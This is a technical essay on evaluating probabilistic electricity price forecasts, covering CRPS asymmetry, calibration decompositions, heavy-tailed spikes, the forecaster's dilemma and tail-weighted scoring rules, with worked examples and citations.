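In the table, doubling the standard deviation adds 0.092 to the CRPS and halving it adds 0.046, exactly half as much. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) proves that this ratio holds for distributions of any shape. The penalty for stating F when the truth is G is ∫ (F − G)², which stays the same if F and G are swapped. Stating a standard deviation of €40 when the truth is €20 therefore adds as much to the CRPS as stating €20 when the truth is €40. The second mistake is a halving, like stating €10 when the truth is €20, but on a scale twice as large. Because the CRPS is in euros, the penalty is also twice as large.

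The energy score with β = 1 has the same asymmetry. The quadratic score, which uses squared densities, has the opposite asymmetry, as does the logarithmic score for normal distributions and several other families. The CRPS and the energy score are symmetric for errors in the mean, so they penalize a forecast that is €10 too high as much as one that is €10 too low.

The choice of score also changes rankings on real data. In a comparison of forecasts of Covid-19 deaths, Buchweitz and colleagues found that one model ranked sixth under the logarithmic score and second under the CRPS, while another ranked second under the logarithmic score and fourth under the CRPS. Forecasters with relatively wide distributions generally ranked at least as high under the logarithmic score as under the CRPS, and those with narrow distributions generally ranked at least as high under the CRPS. The same pattern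 appeared in a retail forecasting competition.

### A tie that the energy score breaks

Now suppose the outcomes at 6 pm and 7 pm are always equal, because both hours share the same signal and noise. One forecaster states this correctly. Another also sees m and forecasts N(m, 1) for each hour, but treats the noise in the two hours as independent.

| Forecast for the two hours | CRPS per hour | ECE per hour | Energy score |
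|---|---|---|---|
| Shared noise, s = 1 (the truth) | 0.564 | 0 | 0.798 |
| Independent noise, s = 1 | 0.564 | 0 | 0.857 |
| Shared noise, s = 0.6 | 0.592 | 0.078 | 0.837 |

The top two forecasts tie on the CRPS and the ECE, but the energy score of the independent forecast is 7% worse.

The third forecaster states the right dependence but is overconfident, and scores worse than the independent one on the CRPS and the ECE but better on the energy score. At s = 0.5 the third forecaster's energy score would be 0.863, and the independent forecast would be better on all three measures. Even in this extreme case of perfect dependence, the forecast with the right dependence has the better energy score only if the error in its widths is moderate.

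### Miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty

Like the Brier score, the average CRPS equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, which shows how much miscalibration or weak discrimination worsens each forecaster's score. The recalibrated forecast is the whole distribution that outcomes follow after a given forecast, and the uncertainty is the average CRPS of the climatological forecast. In the example, outcomes follow N(m, 1) after any forecast centred on m, so the recalibrated score is 0.564 for the first four forecasters.

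| Forecast | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(m, 1), the truth | 0 | 0.234 | 0.798 | 0.564 |
| N(m, 0.25), too narrow | 0.046 | 0.234 | 0.798 | 0.610 |
| N(m, 4), too wide | 0.092 | 0.234 | 0.798 | 0.656 |
| m for certain | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.798 | 0.798 |
| N(0, 2), climatological | 0 | 0 | 0.798 | 0.798 |

The point forecaster has all the information, but the missing spread costs exactly as much as the information is worth.

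On real data the recalibrated distributions are unknown and hard to estimate. In 2005, Candille and Talagrand proposed grouping the days with identical forecasts and using the outcomes of each group. But a continuous forecast is practically never the same on two days, so each group contains one day. The recalibrated forecast is then the outcome itself, its score is zero, and the whole CRPS counts as miscalibration.

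In 2000, the meteorologist Hans Hersbach proposed a practical alternative for ensembles. For each gap between neighbouring members of the sorted ensemble, his method compares the share of members below the gap with the approximate frequency of outcomes below it, squares the difference and weights it by the gap's average width. The sum is the miscalibration, which Hersbach called reliability, and the remainder is discrimination.

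*Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2024) shows that this remainder can be negative. In its counterexample, rescaled here to prices, the ensemble always has the two members €90 and €150, while the price alternates between €110 and €130. The CRPS is 15 and the uncertainty is 5. Hersbach's miscalibration is zero because half of the outcomes lie below the middle of the gap between the members, so the discrimination has to be −10. But the forecast is the same every day, so its discrimination should be zero and its miscalibration should be 10.

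Arnold and colleagues estimate the recalibrated distributions by isotonic distributional regression. This method finds the distributions with the lowest CRPS on the observed outcomes, subject to an ordering constraint. If, at every threshold, one forecast gives at least as much probability as another to prices below it, the recalibrated forecasts must keep that order. The method can therefore combine information from days whose forecasts are similar but not identical, and neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative.

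The constraint has no effect on forecasts that can't be ordered. Two normal distributions with different variances can never be ordered, because their cumulative curves always cross. Arnold and colleagues therefore cut the forecasts off outside a range that contains all the outcomes, which removes most crossings. In one set of normal forecasts, this raised the share of comparable pairs from zero to about 90% or more. They recommend the method for up to about 100,000 forecasts, which is more than a decade of hourly prices.

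The estimated miscalibration depends considerably on the method used. For one-day-ahead ensemble forecasts of rain in Frankfurt, with a CRPS of 0.75 mm, it was 0.34 mm with isotonic regression and 0.08 mm with a slightly modified version of Hersbach's method. Splitting the CRPS by rainfall threshold gave 0.16 mm, and splitting it by quantile level gave 0.18 mm. Arnold and colleagues prove that isotonic regression never gives a lower value than either of these splits. A statement that miscalibration makes up a tenth of a model's CRPS therefore needs to name the method.

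In their weather study of four European cities, the raw ensembles discriminated very well but were poorly calibrated. Among the statistical corrections, methods with a fixed distribution shape discriminated better, while more flexible methods were better calibrated. Real forecasts thus resemble the narrow forecaster in the table more than the climatological one. The methods with the better CRPS are also not always better calibrated.

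### Why the ECE is not the miscalibration term

The ECE and the miscalibration term of the CRPS measure different things. The miscalibration term is in euros per MWh and is twice as large for the wide forecast in the table as for the narrow one, while the ECE is a difference between probabilities and is the same for both.

More importantly, the ECE pools all days, whereas the miscalibration term compares each forecast with the outcomes that follow that kind of forecast. Arnold and colleagues discuss an example of this from Candille and Talagrand. The forecast is uniform between −€100 and €0 on half of the days and between €0 and €100 on the other half, but prices are more likely to fall near −€100 and €100 than near €0. Too many outcomes therefore land in the lower part of the forecast on the low days and in the upper part on the high days. These errors cancel exactly when the days are pooled,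 so the PIT values are uniform and the ECE is zero. The expected CRPS is 16.7, of which miscalibration accounts for 3.3, or a fifth.

Hersbach's term resembles the ECE more closely. For a continuous forecast, it becomes the integral of the squared gap between the PIT curve and the diagonal, with each part of the probability scale weighted by how many euros the forecast spans there. It equals the true miscalibration for the narrow and wide forecasts, 0.046 and 0.092 respectively. In the example with uniform distributions, it is zero, as is the ECE.

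### Do proper scores favour sharpness over calibration?

In their paper on the calibration of electricity price forecasts, Lettner and colleagues argue that proper scoring rules "often prioritize forecast sharpness at the expense of calibration". *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) sets out the more usual view that proper scores reward both in a single criterion. Lettner and colleagues' claim combines several statements, and not all of them are true.

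Narrowing a forecast distribution improves its expected CRPS only until its width matches the real uncertainty. The point forecast is as sharp as a forecast can be, yet it ties for last place.

A miscalibrated forecast can still score better than a calibrated one. The narrow forecast has a better CRPS than the climatological forecast because its discrimination of 0.234 outweighs its miscalibration of 0.046. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) similarly notes that a complex classifier can reach a low loss through accuracy and still be poorly calibrated, which limits the loss as a measure of calibration error. The principle of maximising sharpness subject to calibration would exclude the narrow forecast before comparing widths, while the CRPS only penalises its miscalibration.

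Whether this is a defect depends on how the forecast is used. Outcomes fall below the narrow forecaster's stated 5% quantile on 21% of days. Anyone with a long enough record can correct this by replacing that quantile with the stated quantile below which 5% of outcomes actually fell, which here is the 0.05% quantile. Recalibrating every level in this way lowers the CRPS to 0.564. Recalibration cannot add the missing signal to the climatological forecast. The narrow intervals are dangerous for anyone who uses the forecast uncorrected, even if its CRPS is good.

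The CRPS and the energy score rank a forecast that is too narrow above one that is too wide by the same factor. This is the best support for the claim, but it does not follow from propriety, since the logarithmic score is also proper and ranks normal forecasts the opposite way.

Chung and colleagues give another argument for the claim. They prove that for every quantile model with an ECE of zero on a finite dataset, there is another model with a lower pinball loss at every level and a higher ECE on the same data. An extreme example is a model that has memorised the dataset and predicts the actual outcome at every quantile level. Its pinball loss is zero, but its ECE is 0.5 because every outcome is at or below every quantile. This model would do badly on new days. Their result is about scoring a model on data it has already seen, whereas propriety is about the expected score on outcomes that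 the forecaster doesn't know.

The simulation by Chung and colleagues is more convincing because it uses separate test data. As they trained a neural network on the pinball loss, its test loss kept falling while its calibration on the same data got worse. When they stopped training at the best validation loss, the predictive distributions were narrower than the true noise. They conclude that the balance between calibration and sharpness under the pinball loss is arbitrary and depends on how flexible the model is. In terms of the split above, the network was still gaining discrimination faster than it was losing calibration.

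In their experiments on real data, training on the interval score gave a lower ECE than training on the pinball loss on 15 of 18 datasets, always with wider intervals. This does not show that a low pinball loss requires poor calibration. The interval score is also proper, and it equals the sum of the pinball losses at an interval's two ends multiplied by 2/α, where α is the probability outside the interval. That factor is 4 for a 50% interval and 100 for a 98% interval, so the two training objectives differ only in how much weight they give to the outer quantiles.

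Chung and colleagues also tested a method that estimates quantiles directly from similar data points and then fits a model to these estimates. It had the best ECE on seven of eight standard datasets and also ranked best on the pinball loss, a proper score, ahead of the network trained to minimise that loss directly.

### Training for calibration on electricity prices

Lettner and colleagues tried both kinds of training on hourly European prices. Their first model has two stages. A neural network called NHITS takes the previous 168 hours as input and produces several point forecasts for the next 24, which differ because the network randomly switches off some of its units. Quantile regression then turns these forecasts and calendar information into a predictive distribution. The authors trained this second stage on either the pinball loss or a loss that Chung and colleagues designed for calibration.

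The calibration loss works on a whole batch of forecasts. If too few outcomes fall below a quantile, it pushes the quantile up towards the outcomes above it, and if too many do, it pushes the quantile down. A separate term penalises wide intervals. Lettner and colleagues gave the two terms equal weight, while Chung and colleagues tuned the weight for each dataset.

They also trained a normalizing flow, a model that turns simple random noise into price paths through an invertible function. The three losses they used were the negative log-likelihood (the logarithmic score), the CRPS and the energy score.

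| Model | Training loss | CRPS | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHITS with quantile regression | Pinball loss | 16.87 | 0.107 |
| NHITS with quantile regression | Calibration loss | 21.74 | 0.273 |
| Normalizing flow | Negative log-likelihood | 31.51 | 0.219 |
| Normalizing flow | CRPS | 24.87 | 0.145 |
| Normalizing flow | Energy score | 25.08 | 0.156 |

Training with the calibration loss gave a CRPS 29% worse than training with the pinball loss, and the highest ECE in the table. The CRPS and the ECE rank the four models trained on proper scores in the same order. If proper scores sacrificed calibration for sharpness, we would expect the calibration loss to give the lowest ECE and the two metrics to rank those four models differently.

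An ECE of 0.273 also shows that the model trained on the calibration loss had a biased median and was not simply too sharp. If a forecast's median is right, half of the outcomes fall on each side of it, so its ECE over evenly spread levels can't exceed 0.25, however wrong its width is.

The comparison changes the second-stage model along with the loss, so it does not isolate the effect of the loss. With the pinball loss, the second stage was a separate linear regression for each hour and quantile. With the calibration loss, it was one neural network per hour, with two hidden layers, that produced all the quantiles. Lettner and colleagues suggest that the separate regressions may have been more flexible, and that the calibration loss may not suit prices with strong seasonal shifts and dependence over time. They report one value per setting, without error bars, and in their larger benchmark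 of electricity price models they describe rankings from single runs as indicative.

The flow results show that the choice of proper score matters. Training on the CRPS instead of the likelihood, which is also a proper score, lowered the CRPS by 21% and the ECE by a third. In replacing the likelihood, Lettner and colleagues followed *Semi-Autoregressive Energy Flows* (Si, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which trained flows on the energy score, mostly to avoid a computationally intensive calculation that the likelihood requires. Those flows produced samples of competitive quality, but their likelihoods were generally very poor.

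In the CRPS column, the difference between training on the CRPS and training on the energy score is less than 1%, too small to rank the two. Training on the energy score might have improved the forecast dependence between hours, but neither the CRPS nor the ECE measures that dependence.

Lettner and colleagues are right that training on a proper score did not produce calibrated forecasts. Their best ECE, 0.107, is about the same as that of a normal forecast with half the true standard deviation, and their PIT histograms show bias or overconfidence.

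### What propriety leaves open

A model trained on past data with a proper score may still not find the true distribution. Three ordinary problems can prevent it, and a normal model is again enough to measure them.

Finite data make models overconfident. Suppose we fit a linear regression with 100 normally distributed predictors to 200 days of data by maximum likelihood, which minimises the logarithmic score. The coefficients partly fit the noise, so the errors on these days, which determine the forecasts' standard deviation, are only about 0.71 times the true noise level. On new days, the errors in the coefficients add to the noise, and the forecast errors are about 1.42 times the true noise level. The forecasts' standard deviation is therefore half of what it should be, and the ECE is 0.10. This happens even though the logarithmic score penalises normal forecasts more for being too narrow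 than for being too wide. With 10,000 days of data, the forecasts would be only 1% too narrow.

A wrong model family causes errors that no amount of data removes. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 on half of the days and 2 on the other half, and nobody can tell in advance which kind of day is coming. The true predictive distribution is a mixture with a high peak and long tails, but the model can only produce normal distributions, and which normal distribution is best depends on the score.

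| Training score | Best standard deviation | Outcomes inside the 50% interval | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 1.15 | 59% | 83% | 0.03 |
| Logarithmic score | 1.46 | 66% | 88% | 0.05 |

Training on the CRPS gives the narrower forecast, as the claim about sharpness suggests, and its 90% interval is clearly too short. But this forecast has the lower ECE, because most quantile levels lie in the middle of the distribution, where the wider forecast has larger calibration errors. A retailer worried about extreme bills and a researcher comparing ECEs would therefore choose different models. If the forecast family included the mixture, both scores would lead to the same calibrated forecast.

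Markets also change after training. If a model has learned the noise level perfectly and the noise then doubles, its forecasts will match the narrow ones in the first table, which have an ECE of 0.10. If the noise halves, they will match the wide ones, which have the same ECE. A model trained with a loss designed for calibration would have learned the same width from the same data. In the larger benchmark, Lettner and colleagues trained on data from October 2018 to the end of 2022, which includes the energy crisis, and tested on 2024. A fall in volatility after the crisis would make the forecasts too wide, so it can't by itself explain signs of overconfidence like those in their two-page study.

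Buchweitz and colleagues show that under such shifts a forecaster can gain by hedging. The guarantee that an honest forecast gets the best expected score formally applies to someone who knows the distribution of the outcome. For a forecaster who is unsure of next year's volatility and has to state a single width, the best width may be narrower under the CRPS than under the logarithmic score, as in the example with two noise levels.

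## Heavy tails and spikes

Suppose the price in one delivery hour is €80 per MWh with probability 99.5% and €1,080 with probability 0.5%. A forecaster who knows this states both prices with their true probabilities and has an expected CRPS of 0.005 × 0.995 × 1,000 = 4.975. A forecaster who ignores spikes states €80 with certainty and has an expected CRPS of 0.005 × 1,000 = 5.000. Spikes therefore add about 5 to both forecasters' expected scores, but knowing about them improves the score by only 0.025, or 0.5%.

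The gain is only 0.005² × 1,000 = 0.025 because it depends on the square of the spike's probability. A spike half as likely would add half as much to the average score, but knowing about it would improve the score by only a quarter as much. Under the CRPS, a forecaster who puts the probability at 1% instead of 0.5% scores 0.025 worse, the same as one who ignores spikes. The difference is much larger for a retailer who trusts the forecast without spikes and sells power at a fixed €80. The average price is €85, so the retailer loses an average of €5 per MWh.

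The forecaster who ignores spikes often wins a short test. This forecaster scores 0.025 better in every hour without a spike and 9.975 worse in an hour with one. Over 200 independent outcomes, there is a 37% chance that no spike occurs, in which case this forecaster has the better average score. By the power formula in the section on the energy score, a test needs about 4,900 independent outcomes, or more than 13 years of daily auctions, to detect the difference with 80% probability.

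Neither the ECE on levels up to 99% nor a CRPS computed from 99 percentiles can separate the two forecasts, because every quantile up to level 99.5% is €80 in both. If the ordinary price varies a little around €80, the forecast that ignores spikes has an ECE of only 0.0025, far below the noise floor of 0.016 for a year of daily outcomes.

### One extreme hour under each score

The earlier normal forecast, with a mean of €120 and a standard deviation of €30, shows what happens as the price moves further from the mean. The last column instead uses a Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, the same centre, a scale of €30 and much heavier tails.

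| Price | CRPS, normal forecast | Logarithmic score, normal forecast | Logarithmic score, Student's t forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| €120 | 7.0 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| €180 | 43.6 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| €420 | 283.1 | 54.3 | 12.5 |
| €720 | 583.1 | 204.3 | 15.9 |

Between €420 and €720, the miss doubles from €300 to €600. The CRPS roughly doubles too, while the logarithmic score of the normal forecast almost quadruples because it grows with the square of the miss. In *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, Bolin and Wallin (2019) define a score's sensitivity to outliers as the rate at which it grows with the miss. They point out that the CRPS is not always less sensitive than the logarithmic score. For a Laplace forecast both scores grow linearly, and for the Student's t forecast in the table the logarithmic score grows even more slowly.

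A spike also affects model comparisons differently under the two scores. At €720, the Student's t forecast has a CRPS of 577.9, only 1% better than the normal forecast, so the spike gives both models a large penalty and hardly affects their ranking. Under the logarithmic score, the two forecasts differ by 188 points in the same hour, which can decide a comparison over many months.

In the ECE, the hour counts as one more outcome above the quantiles, whether the price was €420 or €720. In a year of 365 outcomes, it changes the observed share at each level by at most 0.0027.

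The energy score squares the hourly errors, so it reacts more strongly to one large error than the CRPS averaged over the day does. If a single-path forecast is off by €10 in every hour and one of those errors grows to €600, the day's contribution to an average energy score becomes 12 times as large, and its contribution to an average CRPS becomes 3.5 times as large.

### Volatile periods and the scaled CRPS

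Volatile periods can account for much of an average CRPS even when no single hour is extreme. If prices have a standard deviation of €10 on 90% of days and €100 on the other 10%, a forecaster who states the true normal distribution every day has an average CRPS of €10.7, and more than half of it comes from the volatile days.

| Error | Added to the CRPS | Added to the logarithmic score | Added to the scaled CRPS |
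|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow on the calm days (90% of days) | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Too narrow on the volatile days (10% of days) | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

A forecaster who is wrong on the nine calm days out of ten gets a better average CRPS than one who is wrong only on the volatile day, because the same relative error adds ten times as much to the CRPS when the standard deviation is ten times as large. The logarithmic score penalizes that error equally on every day.

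Bolin and Wallin call a score locally scale invariant if a small error, measured in standard deviations of the true distribution, costs the same whatever that standard deviation is. Under the CRPS the cost grows in proportion to the standard deviation, and under the squared error it grows with its square. They do not ask for a score that is unaffected by scale altogether, since such a score would ignore sharpness. Their alternative is the scaled CRPS, written here so that lower is better:

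SCRPS(F, x) = E|X − x| / E|X − X′| + ½ log E|X − X′|.

The first term divides the average distance between forecast and outcome by the distance expected under the forecast, so a large miss is penalized less when the forecast is wide. The logarithm stops forecasters from exploiting this by always issuing wide distributions.

The scaled CRPS is proper, although dividing a score by a quantity that depends on the forecast usually makes it improper. Up to constants, it equals CRPS(F, x)/S(F, F) + log S(F, F), where S(F, F) is the expected CRPS if F is true. When outcomes come from G, the expected CRPS is at least S(G, G), so the expected scaled score is at least S(G, G)/S(F, F) + log S(F, F). For a fixed positive c, c/a + log a is smallest at a = c, so this bound is never below 1 + log S(G, G), and the true distribution attains that value.

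Bolin and Wallin illustrate the difference with two models and two observations. The first observation is 0, and both models predict a mean of 0, but the sharper model has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the other 0.1. The second observation is 0.5, more than five standard deviations from both predicted means. The sharper model's forecast for it has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and the other model's has a mean of 4.9 and a standard deviation of 0.85. The CRPS (1.97 against 2.02) and the logarithmic score (6.38 against 6.42) both favor the less sharp model because it is slightly less wrong about the outlier. The scaled CRPS favors the sharper model, 1.70 against 2.09.

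They also simulated 500 series of 600 values with changing volatility and counted how often each score ranked the true model above one with a wrong noise level. The scaled CRPS and the logarithmic score did so almost equally often, and the CRPS did so considerably less often.

The scaled CRPS also penalizes forecasts that are too narrow more than those that are too wide, reversing the leniency described in the previous section. For normal distributions, halving the standard deviation adds 0.235 to the score and doubling it adds 0.137. But a forecast of a single price has no spread to divide by, so its score is infinite unless the price is exactly right. An ensemble whose members nearly coincide has a similar problem. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) builds on the same idea for forecasts of extremes.

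Scale dependence is sometimes desirable. Bolin and Wallin give the example of disease counts, where a scale-invariant score would give a person in a small county more weight than a person in a large one. On the power market, a loss of €100 per MWh is the same to a trader on a calm day as on a volatile one, and the CRPS weights it equally. The scaled score suits a researcher who wants to know whether a model describes both calm and volatile days correctly.

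### Why expected scores cannot judge a tail

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that, under any proper score, a forecast with a completely wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible.

Let G be the true distribution and F one with a heavier tail, and suppose the forecaster states the mixture M = λF + (1 − λ)G, with a small weight λ. As before, S(F, G) is the expected penalty for stating F when outcomes come from G. Outcomes from M come from F with probability λ and from G otherwise, so

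(1 − λ) S(M, G) = S(M, M) − λ S(M, F).

Because the score is proper, S(M, M) is at most S(G, M), and S(M, F) is at least S(F, F). Inserting both and expanding S(G, M) in the same way gives

S(M, G) − S(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × (S(G, F) − S(F, F)).

The right side goes to zero as λ does. But for any λ > 0, the tail of M is eventually as heavy as the tail of F, up to a constant factor.

Suppose that prices follow a normal distribution with a mean of €120 and a standard deviation of €30. If a forecast replaces 1% of this distribution with a normal distribution that has the same mean but is ten times as wide, its expected CRPS is €0.005, or 0.03%, worse than that of the true distribution. Its probability of a price above €420 is one in 630, while the true probability is practically zero.

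Asking forecasters directly for a property of the tail does not work either. Suppose a score gave its best expected value only to forecasters who state the true highest possible price. Consider two distributions whose highest prices are €500 and €1,000. Any mixture of them has a highest price of €1,000. As the weight of the second distribution grows from 0 to 1, the expected difference between the scores for answering "€500" and "€1,000" shifts linearly from favouring the first answer to favouring the second, so the two answers tie at some mixture. Only "€1,000" is correct there, so no such score can exist. Brehmer and Strokorb show that the same argument applies to the tail index, which measures how slowly the probability of ever higher prices shrinks, and that asking for any finite number of well-behaved additional quantities does not help.

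Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019) had obtained the result for the CRPS and its weighted versions in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*. They also show why the tail index matters. Two distributions with a median of 1 and tail indices of 1 and 1.1 look almost alike, but the level exceeded once in a hundred years is 99 for the first and 138 for the second.

They then ranked several forecasters by CRPS on a million simulated outcomes. The ideal forecaster gives an exponential distribution whose scale changes each time. The climatological forecaster, which uses no current information and gives a heavier-tailed distribution, scores 14.3% worse. An "extremist" multiplies the scale of the ideal forecast by a constant. It scores 6.7% worse than the ideal forecaster with a factor of 1.4 and 22.9% worse with a factor of 1.8, which is also worse than the climatological forecaster.

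Taillardat and colleagues regard these results as a defect, since the extremist's tail belongs to the same family as the ideal one. That criterion is questionable in practice, because at ten times the average outcome the extremist with a factor of 1.8 overstates the probability of exceedance 85-fold, and a user could reasonably consider that worse than the wrong tail family. Taillardat and colleagues propose examining the whole distribution of CRPS values, because after a very high outcome the score is roughly the outcome minus a constant. An index based on this compares the largest scores with the tail of the observations. It applies only to calibrated forecasts, and they leave its formal theory for later work.

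Combining several proper scores does not remove the limit, as Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) prove in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* accordingly warns that small differences in expected score need not mean similar tails. However, the theorem concerns ever more extreme prices, whereas a retailer rarely needs the tail index and instead needs the 99% quantile or the average price in the worst 1% of hours. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that scores exist for these quantities, at least if forecasters report the average together with the quantile. These scores are hard to use because few observations are that extreme.

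### The forecaster's dilemma

An average score over all days reflects performance on spikes poorly, but scoring only the days on which spikes occurred rewards exaggeration. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows this with a simulation in which a signal μ has variance 1/3 and the outcome comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster states this distribution, the unconditional forecaster states the climatological distribution, here a standard normal, and the extremist always shifts the perfect forecast up by 2.5.

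| Forecaster | CRPS, all 10,000 outcomes | CRPS, only outcomes above 1.64 (the highest 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist's overall score is more than four times as bad as the perfect forecaster's, but the extremist scores better on the extreme cases. A very high outcome is partly luck that nobody could foresee. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecaster's mean is 0.67 on average and the extremist's is 3.17, which is closer to 2. The logarithmic score gives the same misleading result, with 2.30 for the perfect forecaster and 1.88 for the extremist, where lower is better.

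If a proper score is multiplied by a weight w(x) that depends on the outcome, the best strategy is to state a density proportional to w(x) times the true one. Scoring only the hours with a spike means using a weight of 1 above some price and 0 below it, so in the example at the start of this section the best-scoring forecast would be €1,080 for certain, every hour. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same problem in a shop that sells out of strawberries by midday and then asks whether anyone predicted it. Even calibrated forecasts look too low on such days.

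Lerch and colleagues found the effect in real forecasts of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. A model with changing volatility had the best CRPS over all quarters, but a simpler model with constant volatility looked better on the roughly 10% of quarters with the lowest growth. In the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models appeared to predict inflation a year ahead better than inflation in the current quarter, which makes no sense.

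The dilemma weakens when outcomes are highly predictable, because chance has little effect on them. Researchers can avoid it entirely by selecting days using information available before the auction. For example, they can study evenings when the weather forecast showed little wind, or when the price forecast gave a spike at least a 5% chance.

### Scores weighted towards extremes

Several scores emphasise extremes and remain proper. The threshold-weighted CRPS puts the weight inside the integral, on the possible prices u instead of the outcome x:

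twCRPS(F, x) = ∫ w(u) (F(u) − 1{u ≥ x})² du.

With w(u) equal to 1 above a threshold r and 0 below it, this adds up the Brier scores for all questions of the form "will the price exceed u?" with u above r. It includes days without a spike, so it penalizes a forecaster who always predicts one. In the simulation above, with r = 1.64, the perfect forecaster scores 0.018, the unconditional one 0.019 and the extremist 0.575.

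In their paper on high-impact events, Allen and colleagues show that the score for an ensemble is simply the ordinary CRPS, computed after replacing any member or outcome below r with r. For the earlier ensemble of €90, €120 and €180 with a price of €150, a threshold of €130 gives members of €130, €130 and €180. The average distance to the outcome is 23.3 and half the average distance between members is 11.1, so the score is 12.2, compared with 20 for the full CRPS. If the price were €110 instead, the outcome would become €130 and the score would be 5.6, because the ensemble included €180. For negative prices, the calculation replaces every positive value with zero.

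The same step works for the energy score. Raising every hourly price in every path to at least €300, for example, makes the score depend only on the spikes and whether they coincide. To reflect the cost of a whole day, a transformation can leave a path unchanged if its average price exceeds a limit and otherwise replace it with a fixed path. This covers days with many moderately expensive hours and no spike. There is no standard transformation for several hours, so users have to choose one.

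Weighting does not make knowledge of rare events count for more. In the opening example, a threshold of €500 changes the expected scores from 4.975 and 5.000 to 2.886 and 2.900, but the relative difference is still 0.5%. This holds for any score built from the distance formula, because with only two possible prices, changing how the score measures distance multiplies both forecasters' scores by the same number.

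Outcome-weighted scores evaluate the forecast's conditional distribution above r when the price exceeds r, and are zero otherwise. They are proper, but they measure only the shape of the tail. Two forecasters who give a spike probabilities of 0.5% and 50% can get the same score, so users need to add a score for whether a spike occurs, such as the Brier score. Outcome-weighted scores are also undefined when no ensemble member exceeds r. If spikes have a probability of 0.5%, 61% of ensembles with 100 independent members drawn from the true distribution have no member above r.

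The censored likelihood score is a version of the logarithmic score that treats all prices up to r as one event. If the price x is above r, the penalty is −log f(x), where f is the forecast's density. Otherwise it is −log F(r). The score needs a density, which an ensemble does not provide. The related conditional likelihood score divides f(x) by the forecast's probability above r, so like the outcome-weighted scores it evaluates only the forecast's shape above r.

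The logarithmic score is more sensitive than the CRPS to errors in small probabilities. If a forecaster puts the chance of the €1,000 spike at 0.1% instead of the correct 0.5%, the expected CRPS worsens by 0.3% and the expected logarithmic score of the stated probability by 13%. The logarithmic score reduces the number of outcomes needed to detect this error with 80% power by much less than these percentages suggest, from about 7,700 with the CRPS to about 4,900.

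Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores generally do not increase the power of tests that compare forecasts. When one of two competing forecasts is the true distribution, the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that the most powerful test compares their unweighted likelihoods. In one experiment, the outcomes were standard normal and the rival forecast had heavier tails. For thresholds far out in the tail, a test with the ordinary logarithmic score had much higher power than tests with any of the weighted scores.

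A high threshold can favour the wrong forecast. In another experiment with 100 outcomes, the truth had a heavy upper tail, and the candidates were a normal distribution and a forecast halfway between it and the truth. As the threshold rose, the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored likelihood increasingly favoured the normal distribution. If no outcome exceeds the threshold, these scores depend only on the probability that each forecast placed above it, so the forecast with the lighter tail scores better. The threshold should therefore be low enough that a good number of outcomes in the test period exceed it. In Germany in 2025, only 40 hours would have exceeded a threshold of €300.

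### Tail calibration

A forecaster can also check whether the tail is calibrated instead of scoring it. Allen, Koh and colleagues use two separate checks for a high threshold t. The occurrence check divides the share of prices above t by the average probability that the forecasts gave to such prices. If 0.5% of prices exceed €300 and the forecasts gave such prices an average probability of 0.3%, the ratio is 1.67, whereas calibrated forecasts would give a ratio of about 1.

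The severity check uses only the prices above t and computes the PIT within the tail,

(F(x) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

If a forecast has F(300) = 0.99 and F(500) = 0.998, a price of €500 gives (0.998 − 0.99)/(1 − 0.99) = 0.8. When the forecast's tail is calibrated, these values are uniform between 0 and 1. Selecting cases by outcome is harmless here because a forecaster who states the true distribution passes the check, and exaggerating the tail would push the values towards zero.

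Neither check is enough alone. A forecast can give spikes a tenth of their true probability and still describe their sizes correctly when they occur. Allen, Koh and colleagues construct a forecaster with the opposite fault. It issues exponential distributions whose scales have the same distribution as the true scales but are independent of them. The average probability of exceeding any threshold is then exactly right. But when an extreme outcome occurs, the true scale is usually large and the forecast scale is not, so the outcome is far larger than the forecaster expected.

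Auto-calibration, the strict condition described in the section on calibration error, guarantees a calibrated tail, but ordinary calibration does not. The main difficulty is again that the checks need a lot of data. With 40 independent exceedances, a perfectly calibrated tail would still have an expected ECE of 0.05 in the severity check, and clustered spikes contain less information than the same number of independent exceedances. The checks also do not rank forecasts, since a calibrated tail can be uninformative.

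*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) adds an adjustable multiple of the tail's miscalibration to the training loss. This makes forecasts of extremes more reliable but does not guarantee calibration.

### When the mean is infinite

If the probability of exceeding x shrinks like x^(−1/γ), where γ is the tail index, the mean is infinite when γ ≥ 1. Auction rules limit day-ahead prices, so their true mean is finite. A fitted distribution may extend beyond these limits, and a Student's t forecast with one degree of freedom or fewer has no finite mean.

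The CRPS then needs the integral formula, which works as long as γ is below 2. Samples are unreliable here because, although any finite ensemble has a finite score, the average distance between its members does not converge as the ensemble grows.

If the outcomes themselves may have an infinite mean, several options remain:

- The energy score with a smaller exponent β requires only that β is less than 1/γ. With β = 0.5, it works up to a tail index of 2. Its unit is then the square root of a euro, and a day with ten times the standard deviation counts about three times as much as a calm one, not ten times.
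- The robust CRPS of Bolin and Wallin replaces each distance with a limit, such as €500, whenever the distance exceeds it. It is proper for every distribution, but it treats a miss of €500 and a miss of €4,000 alike.
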